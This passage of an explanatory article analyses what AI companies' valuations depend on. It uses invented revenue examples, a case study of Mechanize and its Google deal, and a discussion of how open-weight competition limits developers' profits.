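| AI can do the work | Trials of whole jobs and paid projects, including manual work | METR, the Center for AI Safety, employers who run their own trials |
| Buyers use it | How much work customers hand over, and whether they still do so a year later | Customers, payroll companies, statistical agencies |
| They pay a given fraction of the wage | The full cost of a finished piece of work, including checking, compared with the wage for it | Customers' finance departments, freelance marketplaces |
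| This company makes the sales | Every seller's revenue, and how often customers switch | Listed companies' accounts, firms that host several developers' models |
| The shares are cheap enough | Profit margins, the number of shares, planned spending | Prospectuses and quarterly reports |

The price of AI relative to wages is probably the hardest of these to find. Developers publish what they charge per token, the fragment of text that a model reads or writes, but an employer needs to know the cost of a finished set of accounts. In the Remote Labor Index, for example, a single attempt by Fable 5 was cheap, but an acceptable result may have cost more than hiring a freelancer.

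### An invented example

Suppose AI might replace work that now earns $30 trillion a year in wages. All the numbers here are invented. There is a 50% chance that AI will be able to do the work. If it can, buyers use it for 40% of the work and pay 10% of the wage, and one company makes 20% of the sales. That company's expected yearly revenue is

$30 trillion × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2 = $120 billion

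Expected revenue of $120 billion in ten years would justify a price of about $200 billion today, on the assumptions Damodaran used for Anthropic. The $120 billion is the average of $240 billion if AI can do the work and nothing if it can't.

Public arguments about AI are mostly about the chance that it can do the work, which is 50% in this example. If someone became certain that it could, their estimate of expected revenue would double from $120 billion to $240 billion. If the chance stayed at 50% but the price were 50% of the wage, expected revenue would be five times the original figure, or $600 billion.

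| Claim | Invented value | Expected revenue if this value alone rose to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do the work | 50% | $240 billion |
| Buyers use it | 40% | $300 billion |
| Price as a fraction of the wage | 10% | $1.2 trillion |
| The company's share of sales | 20% | $600 billion |

In practice, the values affect one another. If the company charged 50% of the wage, fewer employers would switch. If employers used AI for only 15% of the work at that price, expected revenue would be $225 billion, not $600 billion.

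Capability and price may also move in opposite directions. If several developers learned how to build AI that could do all the work, its success would be certain, but they would compete on price. If the price then fell to 2% of the wage, the company's revenue would be $48 billion, less than half of what it expected when the chance of success was 50%. An investor should therefore estimate each value on the assumption that the claims before it are true. In this example, the investor should estimate the price of AI once it can do everything, which may be much lower than the price now.

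### Mechanize

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, three former researchers at Epoch AI, founded the San Francisco start-up Mechanize in April 2025 to automate all work. Barnett and Besiroglu had earlier bet that AI would progress slowly. Their launch statement with Erdil, *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (2025), is twelve sentences long, not counting a list of investors. The table sorts all twelve and groups neighbouring sentences that make the same point.

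| What the founders wrote | Kind of statement |
|---|---|
| Mechanize will develop virtual workplaces, tests and training data "that will enable the full automation of the economy" | Aim, containing an undated forecast |
| These will cover everything people do in their jobs, including working with others and coping with interruptions (two sentences) | Aim |
| Most of AI's value will come from ordinary work, not from "geniuses in a data center" | Investment thesis |
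| Current models are unreliable and can't carry out long plans, so most of that value is out of reach (two sentences) | Description of AI in 2025 |
| Mechanize will produce the data and tests needed to automate work | Aim |
| AI agents will learn useful skills in its simulations | Capability forecast |
| The market is "absurdly large", because workers earn about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide (two sentences) | Investment thesis |
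| Full automation would probably bring explosive growth and could create vast abundance | Economic forecast, conditional on full automation |
| Mechanize wants to achieve this "as soon as possible" | Aim |

"Geniuses" refers to Amodei's earlier description of powerful AI as a country of geniuses in a data centre. Mechanize's founders are betting against that picture, and they could be right without the company earning anything. They give the size of the world's wages but don't say what fraction of them employers would pay for AI, or why Mechanize would receive any of it.

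Mechanize says on its website that it builds "RL environments" for the leading AI laboratories. It doesn't sell to employers who want to replace workers. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good grade. Dina (2026) explains in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* that each environment combines an instruction, a working body of code and a grader that judges the result. Mechanize doesn't train models and plans no consumer products for the foreseeable future, so its revenue depends on what a few AI developers spend on training.

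That market is tiny compared with the world's $60 trillion in wages. Sacra's *Fleet* estimates that Fleet, a New York company that sells similar environments, had annualized revenue of $60 million in April 2026, up from $1 million in 2025. Other companies also want this business. *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that Mercor, a company worth $10 billion, bought Deeptune, another maker of simulated workplaces, in July. Even if AI developers one day collected trillions of dollars for replacing workers, an investor in Mechanize would still need a reason to expect them to pay much of that money to their suppliers.

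Since its launch, Mechanize has worked mainly on software engineering, where a machine can grade the results. In April 2026 it raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. A month later it released a test that gives an AI agent 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch, according to the Chinese technology site 智东西. Writing an emulator, a program that lets a computer run games made for another machine, is difficult, but it is a much smaller task than automating the economy.

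In August, people familiar with the matter said Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of Mechanize's roughly 35 staff and license its technology, which Mechanize could still license to others. In September, IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) relayed a report that Google had completed the deal. According to the report, Besiroglu and more than ten engineers had moved to Google DeepMind, while Mechanize carried on under a new chief executive. The $1.5 billion figure comes from the talks, so Google may have paid a different amount.

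The investors who valued Mechanize at $500 million may have done very well within months, depending on how much of Google's money went to shareholders rather than staff. Google could want the deal without believing in a $60 trillion market. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reports that people generally considered Google's coding agents worse than those of Anthropic and OpenAI. A large company that is behind in a valuable market will pay a lot to catch up, even if AI never becomes able to do physical jobs such as plumbing.

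The founders' own views also show how little the investment depends on the forecast. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind too, told Patel, a Mechanize investor, in November that his median date for full automation is 2040. Venture funds usually last about ten years, so one that invested at the launch would want its money back by about 2035, when Erdil thinks full automation will probably still not have happened. Fortune reported that Besiroglu told TechCrunch people's wages would rise because they would be more valuable in roles that AI can't perform. That makes sense while automation is partial, but those roles would not exist if AI could do everything. As long as they do exist, Mechanize shouldn't count their wages as part of its market.

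### Full automation with little profit

AI could do all human work without making its developers rich. The most obvious reason is competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Any company with suitable computers can sell access to such a model, so the price stays close to the cost of running it. Developers of closed models can then charge extra only for what their models do better.

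Suppose an insurer's claims department costs $20 million a year in wages. An open-weight model could do the work for $1 million but would make some expensive mistakes. A closed model would avoid $300,000 worth of them. The insurer should pay at most $1.3 million for the closed model, or 6.5% of the old wages. Once the next open-weight model avoids those mistakes too, the closed model will be worth no more than $1 million to the insurer, but its developer will still have to recover the cost of training it.

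More capable AI can make this worse for developers. Once an open-weight model settles every claim correctly, a better model has nothing left to improve. But where customers compete with each other, as trading firms do, they may pay a great deal for a model that is only slightly better than a rival's, however good both are. In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, Damodaran similarly distinguishes mass-market AI, where he expects the companies with the lowest costs to win, from premium AI, where technical skill and access to customers' data can protect prices for longer. He expects the costs of premium AI to be harder to reduce, though, so high prices may not bring high profits.

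Chakravorti (2026), in *The short seller’s argument nobody on the coming mega IPO roadshow wants*, writes that open-weight models are already pushing down the price of running AI by an estimated 30% to 50% a year. At that rate, a service that costs $100 today would cost between $3 and $17 in five years, and its seller would need to sell 6 to 32 times as much to keep the same revenue. Chakravorti gives no source for the estimate, but other figures also show steep falls. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test had fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test. The Chinese company DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output for its open-weight model R1 at its release in January 2025, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1, which had similar scores on several tests.

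So far, these price falls haven't stopped customers from paying for the best models. Anthropic's revenue is still about twice what it spends on computing. Chakravorti thinks the cheaper open-source models do just as well, but Anthropic's customers would hardly have paid so much if that were true of most work. Some have switched, though, so the present evidence suggests that closed models have an advantage, though an insecure one. It can't show whether that advantage would survive once open-weight models could also do whole jobs.

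If developers keep little of the value from AI, customers would gain most because AI would be cheap. Chakravorti also expects durable profits for companies that supply what every AI business needs, as Cisco did with routers for the early internet. But Cisco's shares were so expensive in March 2000 that they took until December 2025 to return to their peak. Suppliers also take risks. Chakravorti reports that Oracle has $248 billion in data-centre leases lasting 15 to 19 years, while its customers' contracts often last five.

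Developers could make large profits even if they kept only a small part of the benefit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had captured about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. If AI produced benefits of $30 trillion a year and developers kept 2.2% as profit, together they would make $660 billion a year. That is still less than the $1 trillion a year implied by Damodaran's figures for all AI companies combined.

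### A profitable company without full automation

A company can also make a lot of money from AI that never does most human work. Suppose AI stops improving when it can do 15% of the work that earns $30 trillion, and only a few companies can build it. The table compares this with full automation at very low prices. These numbers are invented too.

| | Full automation, cheap AI | Partial automation, scarce AI |
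|---|---|---|
| Share of the work AI can do | 100% | 15% |
| Share of that work for which buyers use it | 80% | 60% |
| Price as a fraction of the wage | 2% | 30% |
| The company's share of sales | 15% | 30% |
| Yearly revenue | $72 billion | $243 billion |

The company makes more than three times as much from the less capable AI because the technology is hard to copy, which lets it charge more and keep more of the customers. An investor could reasonably buy its shares, at the right price, while believing that AI will never run a hospital or wire an old house, or refuse to buy shares in the company with the cheap AI while being certain that AI will do both.

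If progress stopped altogether, this company would also be in danger, because competitors would have time to catch up. It may do best by staying a year or two ahead on work that customers value highly. That requires continual spending on new models, so its profits could be disappointing even if its revenue is large.

### Questions to ask

1. Which parts of the statement describe an aim, which predict what AI will do, and which concern money?
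2. What exactly will the AI be able to do, by when, and how likely does the speaker think this is?
3. Who already pays for it, and have they handed over more work since they started?
4. What does a finished piece of work cost, including checking, compared with the wage and with the best open-weight model?
5. Does the company sell to the employers whose wages it counts, and why would they choose it over a competitor?
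6. How much revenue does the share price require, and could the company earn that if its AI never did most human work?
7. If the forecast came true for every developer at once, what could this company still charge?
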